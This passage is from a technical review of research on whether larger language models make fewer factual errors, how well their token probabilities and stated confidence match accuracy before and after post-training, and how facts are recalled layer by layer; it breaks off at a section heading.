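The paper gives conflicting sources for its starting rates. Its limitations section attributes them to a separate linear fit, which would make the multiplication above only approximate, but the caption of the results table attributes both columns to the logistic fit. The caption is probably right, because adding the published slope to the log-odds of the starting rate reproduces the published rise in each case tried (for Qwen3-32B on FActScore, 13.8% becomes 45.5%). The linear fit, reported in an appendix, gives that model a starting rate of 20% and a rise of 22 points. That is a relative rise of 110%, less than half the headline figure.

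Even without snowballing, error rates could rise by a larger factor in larger models if every model begins with well-known facts and ends with obscure ones. The formula that Smith and colleagues fitted to scholarly references gives a rough estimate of this effect, if one minus its quality score stands in for the error rate. Moving from a topic with a million works to one with a thousand multiplies the error rate by 1.2 for a model with 8 billion parameters, by 1.8 at 70 billion and by 2.5 at 405 billion. The formula doesn't depend on earlier mistakes, and the ratio grows because the larger models start with few errors.

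The decline may also not be general. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) examined Llama-3.1-8B on WildHallucinations and found no systematic rise in false claims towards the end of its answers. For the same model and test, Chakrabarti's figures imply a rise from 45% to 87%. One likely reason for the difference is the choice of subjects. Chakrabarti used 48 of middling difficulty, excluding those on which models were nearly always right or wrong. The other study drew on the full set of 7,917 queries and also removed vague claims, which made up about a fifth of all claims.

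### One false claim after another

Chakrabarti also measured how often one false claim follows another in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The figures below cover only answers with both true and false claims, which partly controls for the subject's difficulty.

| Qwen3 parameters | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Ratio | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
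| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 |

The ratio rises steadily with model size, but the difference is flat from 1.7 billion parameters up. The 8-billion-parameter model is less likely to make a false claim after a false one than the smallest model is after a true one. In a smaller run in which the models always picked the most likely token, the ratio peaked at 4 billion parameters and was lower at 8 and 14 billion.

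To explain the pattern, Chakrabarti compares each model's token probabilities, $p_M$, with those of a stronger model, $p_O$. Their disagreement about a token $x$ is $\delta(x) = \log p_M(x) - \log p_O(x)$. Averaged over the tokens the smaller model might produce, the squared disagreement splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \underbrace{(\mathbb{E}[\delta])^2}_{\text{squared mean gap}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}[\delta]}_{\text{"risk"}}.$$

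Suppose a model gives "Florence" and "Rome" 50% each as Dante's birthplace, and the stronger model gives them 80% and 20%. The disagreements in log probability are −0.47 and 0.92. They partly cancel, so the mean gap is only 0.22 and its square 0.05, while the variance is 0.48. Chakrabarti suggests that the variance matters because the model has to pick one token. Once it has written "Rome", the rest of the answer builds on that.

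From 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, the variance's share of the total grew from 31% to 49%, which Chakrabarti presents as risk taking over with scale. However, the variance and the squared mean both shrank, and the squared mean shrank faster. Some of this difference is mathematical. When two sets of probabilities are close, the mean gap is about half the variance, so its square shrinks faster than the variance as they get closer. If the model in the example improves to 70% and 30%, the variance falls from 0.48 to 0.06, yet its share rises from 91% to 99%. Since the stronger model was Qwen3-32B, the 14-billion-parameter model was probably the most similar to it.

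The study's best evidence for a causal effect is an intervention on six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. At points where the stronger model strongly preferred a token that the smaller one underrated, Chakrabarti replaced the smaller model's probabilities with

$$q(x) \propto p_M(x)\,e^{-\lambda(\delta(x)-\mu)^2 + \nu\,\delta(x)}.$$

The squared term makes tokens less likely the further their disagreement is from the mean, $\mu$, and the term with $\nu$ keeps the mean unchanged. This cut false claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. For Qwen3-14B, for example, the share of false claims fell from 22% to 9%. Increasing the variance of the disagreement, instead of reducing it, gave little or no improvement in the Qwen3 and OLMo models, which suggests that the benefit didn't come just from disturbing the text.

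These reductions are upper limits. The method needs the stronger model to run alongside the smaller one, which also adds information about which tokens are doubtful and may prevent false claims unrelated to earlier ones. Four of the six models contributed only about 20 answers each, and Chakrabarti chose the best setting for each model after seeing the results. All the labels depend on an AI verifier that Chakrabarti did not check against human judgments.

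A second version changed the probabilities only between one false claim and the next, and prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims. But Chakrabarti had selected pairs in which the second claim was false, so almost any change to the text could only reduce the number of false claims. In the table above, the claim after a false one is true without any intervention 32% of the time for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 40% for the 4-billion model and 50% for the 8-billion model. The intervention prevented 21–28%, 50–52% and 33–39% of the second false claims respectively, which is not clearly better than drawing a new continuation at random.

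In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the conversation histories of models of different sizes to separate the effect of earlier errors from the difficulty of the subject. Their task needs no factual recall. The prompt lists words with a number for each, and at every turn the model adds one word's number to a running total. The researchers made a chosen share of the earlier totals wrong and scored only whether the model's next addition was correct. With an error-free history, larger models were more accurate at turn 100, and models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. With more errors in the history, accuracy fell at every size, including in Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.

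A planted error barely affected GPT-4o's biographies, but each biography contained only one, in a sentence that the later claims did not depend on. In Sinha and colleagues' task, the errors filled much of the history and had the same form as the next answer. These errors also had no effect when Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, even if every earlier total was wrong. Chakrabarti ran all the models without reasoning, so the ratios in the table may not apply to models that reason first.

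## Does confidence match accuracy better in larger models?

A false claim does less harm if the model gives it with low confidence, because a user can then check it and a program can discard it. Larger models would therefore be more trustworthy if their confidence matched their accuracy better. Whether it does depends on how researchers measure confidence, by token probabilities or by the model's stated confidence, and on whether they test a base model or a post-trained one.

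### Multiple-choice questions

Early evidence suggested that larger models are better calibrated. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic's base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters on large collections of multiple-choice questions. Each prompt labelled the options with letters, and the model's confidence in an option was the probability it gave to that letter. This avoids the problem of one answer having many wordings. Calibration almost always improved with size, and the largest model was well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

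Calibration depended on the prompt's format. It improved when the prompt included a few solved examples, and got much worse when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last answer option with "none of the above", which even the 52-billion-parameter model chose too rarely. They also found no noticeable relationship between accuracy and calibration error across tasks. This is some evidence that greater accuracy alone doesn't explain why larger models were better calibrated, although a comparison across tasks can't establish what happens across model sizes.

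OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) measured calibration in a model of undisclosed size. Before post-training, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to options A to D closely matched how often each was right on a subset of the MMLU exam questions. After post-training, the match was much worse. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on questions from US medical licensing exams. When GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale, but the evidence is weak because the two models differ in much more than size.

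### Why predicting text makes a model calibrated

Base models aren't explicitly trained to give calibrated answers, so it is a little surprising that they do. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give an explanation that also predicts when calibration should fail. They measure confidence by sampling 50 answers to the same question, grouping those that mean the same thing, and taking the largest group's share. If 35 of the 50 answers name Warsaw, however they word it, the confidence is 70%. A calibrated model's most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%.

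Suppose it is right on only 60% of them. The model could then lower its training loss by moving some probability from its favourite answer to the others whenever its confidence is 70%. The loss on a question is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer, so correcting the confidence from 0.7 to 0.6 saves on average

$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023$$

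per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They then assume that training finds any improvement that is easy for the network to learn. They have only partial proofs for this step, but it is a modest assumption, since it doesn't require the model to be anywhere near the best possible one.

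The adjustment is easy to learn only if the network can estimate, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to give each answer. It can plausibly do this when asked for the capital of France, but usually not for a long arithmetic problem that it solves step by step, because it has not yet worked through the steps that determine the answer. The theory, which does not involve parameter count, therefore predicts good calibration for base models that answer directly, but makes no such prediction for models that reason first or for those whose post-training used a different kind of loss.

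Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of factual questions and two of mathematical problems. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with 1 billion parameters or fewer, and calibration error was unrelated to accuracy. Small base models are wrong more often, but their answers also vary more, so their confidence is lower. Base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step through the mathematical problems. On school-level problems, the most common answer was nearly always right, but it made up well below 100% of the answers because many attempts went wrong.

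It is unclear how to reconcile this with the gains from size that Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that the earlier study measured calibration on the next token in multiple-choice questions, while theirs measured it on the meaning of free answers. Multiple-choice questions also require a model to match each letter to its option, which small models may do badly. The prompts may matter too, since every prompt in the later study contained five solved examples, and examples also improved calibration in the earlier one. If so, part of the improvement with size in the earlier study came from larger models handling the format better.

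### What post-training changes

Reinforcement learning, which most developers use in post-training, rewards answers instead of matching the probabilities of a text. Take a question on which a model can justify 60% confidence in one answer and 40% in another, and suppose each right answer earns one point. If the model gives the first answer with probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$0.6\,p + 0.4\,(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2\,p,$$

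which is highest at $p = 1$. Training on this reward pushes the model to give the first answer every time. Its token probability then approaches 100%, while the answer is still right only 60% of the time. Text prediction would have penalised this heavily, because the model would assign almost no probability to an answer that is right in 40% of cases.

Kadavath and colleagues saw this overconfidence in models trained with human feedback and corrected for it by raising every probability to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is called the temperature, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With two options and $T = 2.5$, a confidence of 95% becomes 76% and one of 99% becomes 86%. The same temperature largely repaired calibration on three tests. With two options, the correction doesn't change how answers rank by confidence, so in such cases post-training must have distorted the confidence values much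 more than their ranking.

The type of post-training seems to affect calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base model was fairly well calibrated, and so was a version trained only to imitate written answers, using the same kind of loss as in pretraining. A version with further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers was far more overconfident.

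Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, found that calibration worsened at every stage of post-training. They measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in an answer, and tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on trivia questions from TriviaQA. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.16 after imitation training, 0.20 after preference training and 0.21 after a final stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. However, averaging token probabilities overstates the probability of a multi-token answer. If a name takes three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.99 and 0.99, the average is 0.83, but the probability of the whole name is only 0.49. Some of the error therefore comes from how the study measures confidence.

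The same study is one of the few to compare post-trained models of several sizes with their base versions. Tan and colleagues took answers from Alibaba's post-trained Qwen2.5 models and used each model's base version to calculate the probabilities of the same tokens. They also trained a linear map, without correctness labels, to estimate the base model's last-layer vector from the post-trained model's. The table gives the ECE on TriviaQA.

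| Parameters | Post-trained model's own probabilities | Base model's probabilities | Probabilities after the linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 14 billion | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 32 billion | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 72 billion | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Calibration improves with size in all three columns, but post-training affects it more than size does. The post-trained 72-billion-parameter model is worse calibrated than the 7-billion-parameter base model. Some of the improvement in the first column may also come from higher accuracy alone, because larger models get more trivia questions right, which lowers an overconfident model's ECE even if its confidence stays the same.

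The linear map recovers most of the lost calibration, so the last-layer vector of a post-trained model still contains much of the information that its output probabilities no longer reflect. Base models are not always well calibrated, though. On three other sets of open-ended questions, the probabilities they gave to answers from post-trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters still had ECEs of 0.16 to 0.32. The theory of Nakkiran's group does not imply that a base model will be calibrated on answers from a different model.

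### Calibration over whole passages

A question with a short answer tests only the beginning of what a model writes. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, studied text of up to 1,024 tokens. A model is entropy calibrated if, on average, it finds its own text exactly as surprising as it finds human text:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim \hat p}\bigl[-\log \hat p(\hat y)\bigr]}_{\text{entropy of the model's own text}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*}\bigl[-\log \hat p(y)\bigr]}_{\text{log loss on human text}}.$$

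Here $\hat p$ is the model's distribution over texts and $p^*$ is the distribution of human-written texts. For a single word, suppose a model gives two options probabilities of 90% and 10%, while people use them 60% and 40% of the time. The model's entropy is 0.47 bits, but its log loss is 1.42 bits because people often choose the word the model gave only 10%, so the model is overconfident. If people always chose the first word, the log loss would be 0.15 bits and the model would be underconfident.

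Base models become miscalibrated over long passages. Their entropy per token rises as they write, while their log loss on human text stays flat or falls slightly. The usual explanation is that small errors build up. When the model picks an odd word, the context becomes unlike anything in the training data, so the model is less certain of the next word and the text becomes less coherent. This resembles a decline in accuracy within an answer, but entropy measures how predictable the text is to the model and does not directly measure whether its claims are true.

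Cao and colleagues measured the gap between entropy and log loss in Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 base models with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued Wikipedia articles, short stories or solutions to programming problems. The gap was fairly close to a power law in parameter count, $N^{-b}$, but for ordinary text $b$ was close to zero, so the gap changed little with model size.

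To see why, they analysed a simplified model that counts words in its training data and then draws words in proportion to the counts. Whenever it draws a word that it saw only once, it "derails" and writes near-random text from then on. How often this happens depends on how the data distribute their words. If the $i$-th most common word has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, the probability of drawing a word seen only once, after training on $m$ words, is

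$$C_\alpha\, m^{1/\alpha - 1},$$

where $C_\alpha$ is a constant. For $\alpha = 1.5$, a hundred times more data cuts this probability by 78%. For $\alpha = 1.1$, which is typical of ordinary language, it cuts it by only 34%. More data turns yesterday's rare words into familiar ones, but when the tail of the distribution is heavy, it also brings in nearly as many new words that appear once. (The share of facts seen only once plays a similar part in Kalai and Vempala's bound on hallucination.)

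| Material | $\alpha$ | Predicted exponent | Measured, Pythia and Llama 2 | Measured, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.92 | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Short stories | 1.11 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Program code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

In the newer families, a tenfold increase in size reduces the error by about 26% on text and 55% on code. In the older families, the same increase reduces the error by about 37% on code and not at all on text. Code has the lightest tail and improves fastest, which fits the theory, but the two kinds of text behave alike, so little more than two points support the relationship. The formula doesn't strictly apply to the Wikipedia articles, because with $\alpha$ below 1 the frequencies of an unlimited vocabulary cannot add up to 1.

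The formula concerns the amount of training data, and Cao and colleagues apply it to parameter count by assuming that the two grow together. But every Pythia model trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so the theory, taken literally, predicts no improvement with size for Pythia, even on code. The theory may correctly explain why more data helps so little but still omit any effect of extra parameters.

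Most people use post-trained models, which can write long coherent answers. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning makes this possible by lowering entropy, but it also raises log loss on human text. In the largest models, entropy is now too low. Cao and colleagues also proved that a procedure could in principle lower entropy without raising log loss if it could predict how uncertain the rest of a text would be after each possible next word, but this procedure is impractical to run.

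### A stated confidence that hardly changes

People who use a model through a chat window cannot see token probabilities, so they can only ask the model how sure it is. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) asked 11 post-trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and from a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Calibration generally improved with size because accuracy rose towards the models' stated confidence, rather than because larger models expressed more doubt. The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests.

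Calibration that improves only because accuracy rises is of little use to a user. If three models state 90% confidence on every answer and are right 50%, 70% and 85% of the time, the gap shrinks from 40 points to 20 to 5, but all three have an AUROC of 0.5, meaning their stated confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. If accuracy rose past 90%, calibration would start to get worse because the model would be underconfident.

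The Qwen2.5 models in Shen's study come fairly close to this. On ARC-Challenge they scored as follows.

| Parameters | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 34% | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 1.5 billion | 67% | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| 3 billion | 75% | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| 7 billion | 88% | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| 14 billion | 92% | 0.02 | 0.66 |

ECE falls by a factor of more than 20, while AUROC rises only from about chance to 0.66. The one exception to the pattern, the step from 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, supports the explanation. Accuracy rises there, but ECE gets slightly worse. If nearly all of the error is overconfidence, average stated confidence is accuracy plus ECE, or about 88% for the smaller model and 98% for the larger, so confidence rose slightly more than accuracy.

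Calibration of this kind is also cheap to obtain without a larger model. Shen used 200 questions with known answers to fit a curve that converts stated confidence into a more realistic number. The curve has the form

$$\hat c = \sigma\bigl(a\,\text{logit}(c) + b\bigr), \qquad \text{logit}(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c},$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from the formula for scholarly references, $c$ is the stated confidence, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters was right on only 26% of the science questions, about what guessing would achieve, and its ECE was 0.69. After the correction, its ECE was 0.03, almost as low as that of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Its AUROC stayed at 0.52, because an increasing curve never changes which of two answers has the higher confidence.

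Adjusting the temperature worked for Anthropic's models in 2022 but fails here. It is equivalent to setting $b$ to zero, so even a very high temperature can't bring a confidence from above 50% to below 50%. If a model always states a confidence above 50% and is right 26% of the time, an error of at least 0.24 remains, and Shen measured 0.26.

Stated confidence is useful in practice if it can be used to decide which answers to pass on to a person. Shen looked for confidence thresholds above which a statistical guarantee would keep the error rate below 20%. Only 3 of the 22 combinations of model and test had one. Two were on ARC-Challenge, where the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models made so few errors that almost every answer could pass. The third, on TruthfulQA, was the only one where filtering by confidence reduced the error rate much. The 14-billion-parameter model was wrong on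 21.5% of all questions there, but on only 14.2% of those above its threshold, which made up 44% of the total. No combination had a threshold for an error rate below 10%. These models ran with their weights rounded to save memory, so the full-precision versions might do somewhat better.

### Beyond small models

Post-training may improve the calibration of stated confidence while worsening that of token probabilities. In the OLMo 2 model that Tan and colleagues followed, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.30 to 0.21 over the three stages, while the ECE of token probabilities rose from 0.16 to 0.21.

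*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of measuring confidence on 11 models, whose known sizes range from 7 to 123 billion parameters. It tested whether confidence stays the same when only the wording of a prompt or answer changes, and whether it changes when the answer's meaning does. Larger models did mildly better on these tests, though the gains varied by model family and method. Gains in calibration and discrimination were also weaker than in earlier studies, which often examined only one confidence measure.

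Xia and colleagues found that stated confidence depended little on an answer's meaning. On the two question sets whose results they highlight, it differed by only 0.03 to 0.07 more between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that names Warsaw on one attempt and Paris on the next would thus state nearly the same confidence both times. On the Wikidata questions of Mallen and colleagues, the probability of the answer's tokens separated right from wrong answers much better than stated confidence did, with an average AUROC of 0.84 compared with 0.66.

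*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) uses a different test, which varies difficulty without changing the kind of question. It gives a model a person's sex and an age the person has reached, then asks it to guess the age at death and state the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability. On the hardest questions, with a margin of 1 year, the stated confidence of 11 models averaged 34%, but their guesses had only about a 10% chance of being right. On the easiest questions, the models were underconfident. Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard-easy effect.

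A model whose confidence hardly responds to difficulty will be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues measure this effect as the slope of overconfidence against difficulty, where 1 means that confidence doesn't respond to difficulty at all and 0 means that it responds fully. Six ordinary chat models had an average slope of 0.73, and one of them, Claude Haiku 3, had a slope of 0.996. Five models that reason before they answer had an average slope of 0.17, and their average ECE was 0.04, compared with 0.15 for the chat models. The reasoning models come from different developers and differ from the chat models in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, but the gap is much larger than any that size produces in the same study.

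ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all since superseded, on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some of the questions need calculation or spatial reasoning, some ask for a particular word in a well-known book, and some are unanswerable without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, answered 82.7% correctly. ffrench-Constant and colleagues name Claude Opus 4.6 as the best calibrated and conclude that accuracy and calibration are separate qualities.

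The conclusion is reasonable, but that comparison hardly supports it, because both models have a Brier score of 0.103 to three decimal places. The Brier score also depends on accuracy, not just calibration. A model with accuracy $a$ that always states $a$ as its confidence is perfectly calibrated and scores $a(1-a)$, which is 0.25 at 50% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%. In each generation of models in the study, the larger one had the lower Brier score, but higher accuracy alone could account for some of the difference.

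A human volunteer's results are a better argument for separating the two. With internet access and one minute per question, the volunteer got 70.5% right and had a Brier score of 0.105, almost the same as Gemini's. Always stating 70.5% confidence would have scored 0.208, so the volunteer's judgments about individual questions halved the score. Gemini's judgments lowered its score only from 0.143 to 0.103. The small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, so a user would have been better off ignoring its stated confidence and assuming 50% every time.

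### Discrimination at equal accuracy

In the Qwen2.5 family, AUROC generally rises with size, and on TruthfulQA it rises with each increase in model size, from 0.48 to 0.63. Unlike ECE, AUROC does not improve merely because a model is right more often. But a more accurate model gets different questions wrong, and its mistakes may be easier or harder to recognise. Testing whether size itself helps would require comparing models of different sizes that are equally accurate.

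Shen's results include six pairs of models that can be used to compare AUROC across model sizes at similar accuracy, though none of the studies above was designed for this comparison. In each pair, accuracy differs by about 2 points or less, and the larger model has at least 1.5 times as many parameters.

| Test | Smaller model | Larger model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0% and 75.8% | 0.554 and 0.538 |
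| ARC-Challenge | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 12B | 87.9% and 89.2% | 0.579 and 0.509 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Gemma 3 1B | 22.4% and 23.7% | 0.477 and 0.489 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | 42.9% and 41.6% | 0.495 and 0.468 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Gemma 3 4B | 42.9% and 41.2% | 0.495 and 0.527 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 12B | 69.2% and 67.1% | 0.581 and 0.640 |

The larger model's confidence separates correct from incorrect answers better in three pairs and worse in the other three. With this many questions, chance shifts each AUROC by roughly 0.02 to 0.03, so most of the differences mean little. The two largest differences involve the same two models and point in opposite directions. The pairs give no sign of a strong effect of size below 14 billion parameters, but differences in training could easily hide a modest one, because the pairs mix developers and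 the smaller model is always a Qwen model.

The life-table test allows a comparison within one family over a wider range, because no model can score above 56.8% on it and most come close. Llama 3.1 scored 48.4% with 8 billion parameters and 53.5% with 70 billion. Its slope of overconfidence against difficulty fell only from 0.94 to 0.87. This means roughly that when the chance of success drops by 50 points, the smaller model lowers its stated confidence by about 3 points and the larger one by about 6. Calibration got worse, with ECE rising from 0.14 to 0.19, because average confidence rose from 60% to 72%, more than twice as much as accuracy. In this comparison, nearly nine times as many parameters did not make stated confidence much more informative, though the questions test a sense of probability more than factual recall.

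The results from 2022 are more encouraging, but they concern a different kind of confidence. Kadavath and colleagues showed base models one of their own answers, asked whether it was true or false, and measured the probability the models assigned to "true". Larger models were better at judging their answers in almost all cases. The researchers also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. After training only on trivia, larger models generally had a higher AUROC on three other tasks, including arithmetic and programming. Accuracy also rose with size in these experiments, so they do not separate better discrimination from higher accuracy either.

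In one experiment, models judged answers written by models of other sizes. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a small model had written them than when a large model had. A larger model therefore has a harder task when it judges its own answers, because its mistakes are more plausible. If its AUROC is the same as a smaller model's, its judgment may have improved just enough to offset this difficulty, but its confidence is still no more useful for deciding which of its answers to trust.

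## How is a fact recalled layer by layer, and where does recall go wrong?

When a model puts a landmark in the wrong city, it may never have stored the right one, or the right one may have been present in the middle layers and then lost. Fixing the first problem requires more training data or more parameters, while fixing the second might require only a change in how the model produces its answer. The user sees the same wrong answer in both cases, so researchers need a description of successful recall to tell them apart. The standard description dates from 2022 to 2024 and is based mainly on models with 1.5 to 6 billion parameters.

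### From "Space Needle" to "Seattle"

Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". In the standard account, recall has three stages:

1. In the early and middle layers, feed-forward networks add facts about the Space Needle to the vector at the last token of its name. They add many kinds of facts, because at this position the network has not yet processed the words that say which one the prompt needs.
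2. Attention carries the relation ("is in downtown") to the last position of the prompt. In later layers, attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention module, then pick the city out of the subject's vector and copy it to the last position.
3. The final layers raise the score of "Seattle" until it is the likeliest token.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, found evidence for the first stage with a method known as causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, three times on each prompt. The first run was normal, and they saved every vector. In the second, they added random noise to the subject's tokens, which made "Seattle" less likely. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one of the saved vectors, $h$. The effect of that vector is

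$$\text{IE}(h) = P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise},\ h\ \text{restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise}).$$

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the vector at the last subject token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

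Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, examined what the subject's vector contains in the same GPT-2 model and in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They decoded this vector into tokens with the logit lens and counted how many of the top 50 appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For Iron Man, the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". The share of related tokens rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Switching off ten early feed-forward networks at the subject's position reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention there reduced it by less than 30%.

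To test the second stage, Geva and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to the subject over several neighbouring layers at a time. Doing this in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words of the prompt cut it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect at earlier layers, so the relation seems to reach the last position before the fact does. For 68% of the prompts in GPT-2, the final answer was the top token in the output of at least one attention module. That answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention does more than pass on the vector's top token.

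In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied this selection more closely, mostly in Pythia-2.8B, and found that the model adds up several partial answers. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", some attention heads attend to the subject and raise the scores of things connected with it, such as Italy and Rome. Others attend to the relation and raise the scores of countries in general. The scores below are invented.

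| | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that read the subject | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Heads that read the relation | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Sum | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The model answers "Italy" because both groups of heads promote it, and neither group is enough alone. Other heads do the work of both groups, and feed-forward networks also promote countries. Heads that read the subject work much the same way whatever the question, so one of them still promotes "basketball" when the question is which country Michael Jordan is from. Wrong candidates are therefore a normal part of recall. If the heads that read the subject contributed nothing, the model would name whichever country the other components promote most strongly.

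*Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) describes the last stage of recall for questions with several right answers, such as cities in a country. It reports that feed-forward networks in the middle and later layers promote all the valid answers, later layers suppress those the model has already given, and the final layers raise the scores of the rest. A drop in a right answer's score late in the network therefore doesn't always mean that recall has failed.

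### Is a fact in one place?

Meng and colleagues also tested their account that the middle layers store facts by changing the weights of a single feed-forward network so that the model placed the Space Needle in Paris. Such edits worked well, but their success is weak evidence of where the model had stored the original fact. If a fact sits where causal tracing locates it, edits should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this for 652 facts in GPT-J. At layer 6, the usual layer for such edits, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

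Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, argue that no single layer holds a fact. They used 2,000 prompts per model, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They first froze the vector for Merkel's name after a given layer and checked whether the model still answered "German". Then they searched for a minimal set of layers that had to process her name, while the skipped layers received vectors from a prompt about Bill Gates.

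| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average layer after which the subject needs no more processing | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Facts for which the route skips at least one layer | 33% | 79% |
| Facts with a second, different route | 80% | 83% |
| Average layer at which the second search's route ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |

Most facts needed several layers, but far from all of them. Hochman and colleagues note that the second routes may play no part in an ordinary run, since they appear only when someone intervenes. Even so, the results make it hard to say that a model retrieves a fact at one particular layer. In Llama, the vector from the end of the main route by itself restored the right answer for only about 56% of facts. For the others, the last position also needed information from earlier layers.

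*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a similar spread in a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Restoring any single feed-forward network had an effect of no more than about 0.03. Restoring the first layer's attention and the next eight feed-forward networks together had an effect of 0.94. The effect was 0.78 when only those feed-forward networks were restored and 0.24 when only the attention was.

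The modules that matter most for recall also vary between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models and confirmed that early feed-forward networks are important in GPT and Llama models. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on them, early attention mattered more. The evidence for this is not clear-cut, because in one of the three tests, cutting individual modules out of the restored run barely reduced the effect of attention in these models. The four models presented in detail all have 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so size probably doesn't explain the difference. Someone comparing a small Llama model with a large Qwen model could easily mistake this family difference for an effect of scale.

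### Never retrieved, lost or displaced

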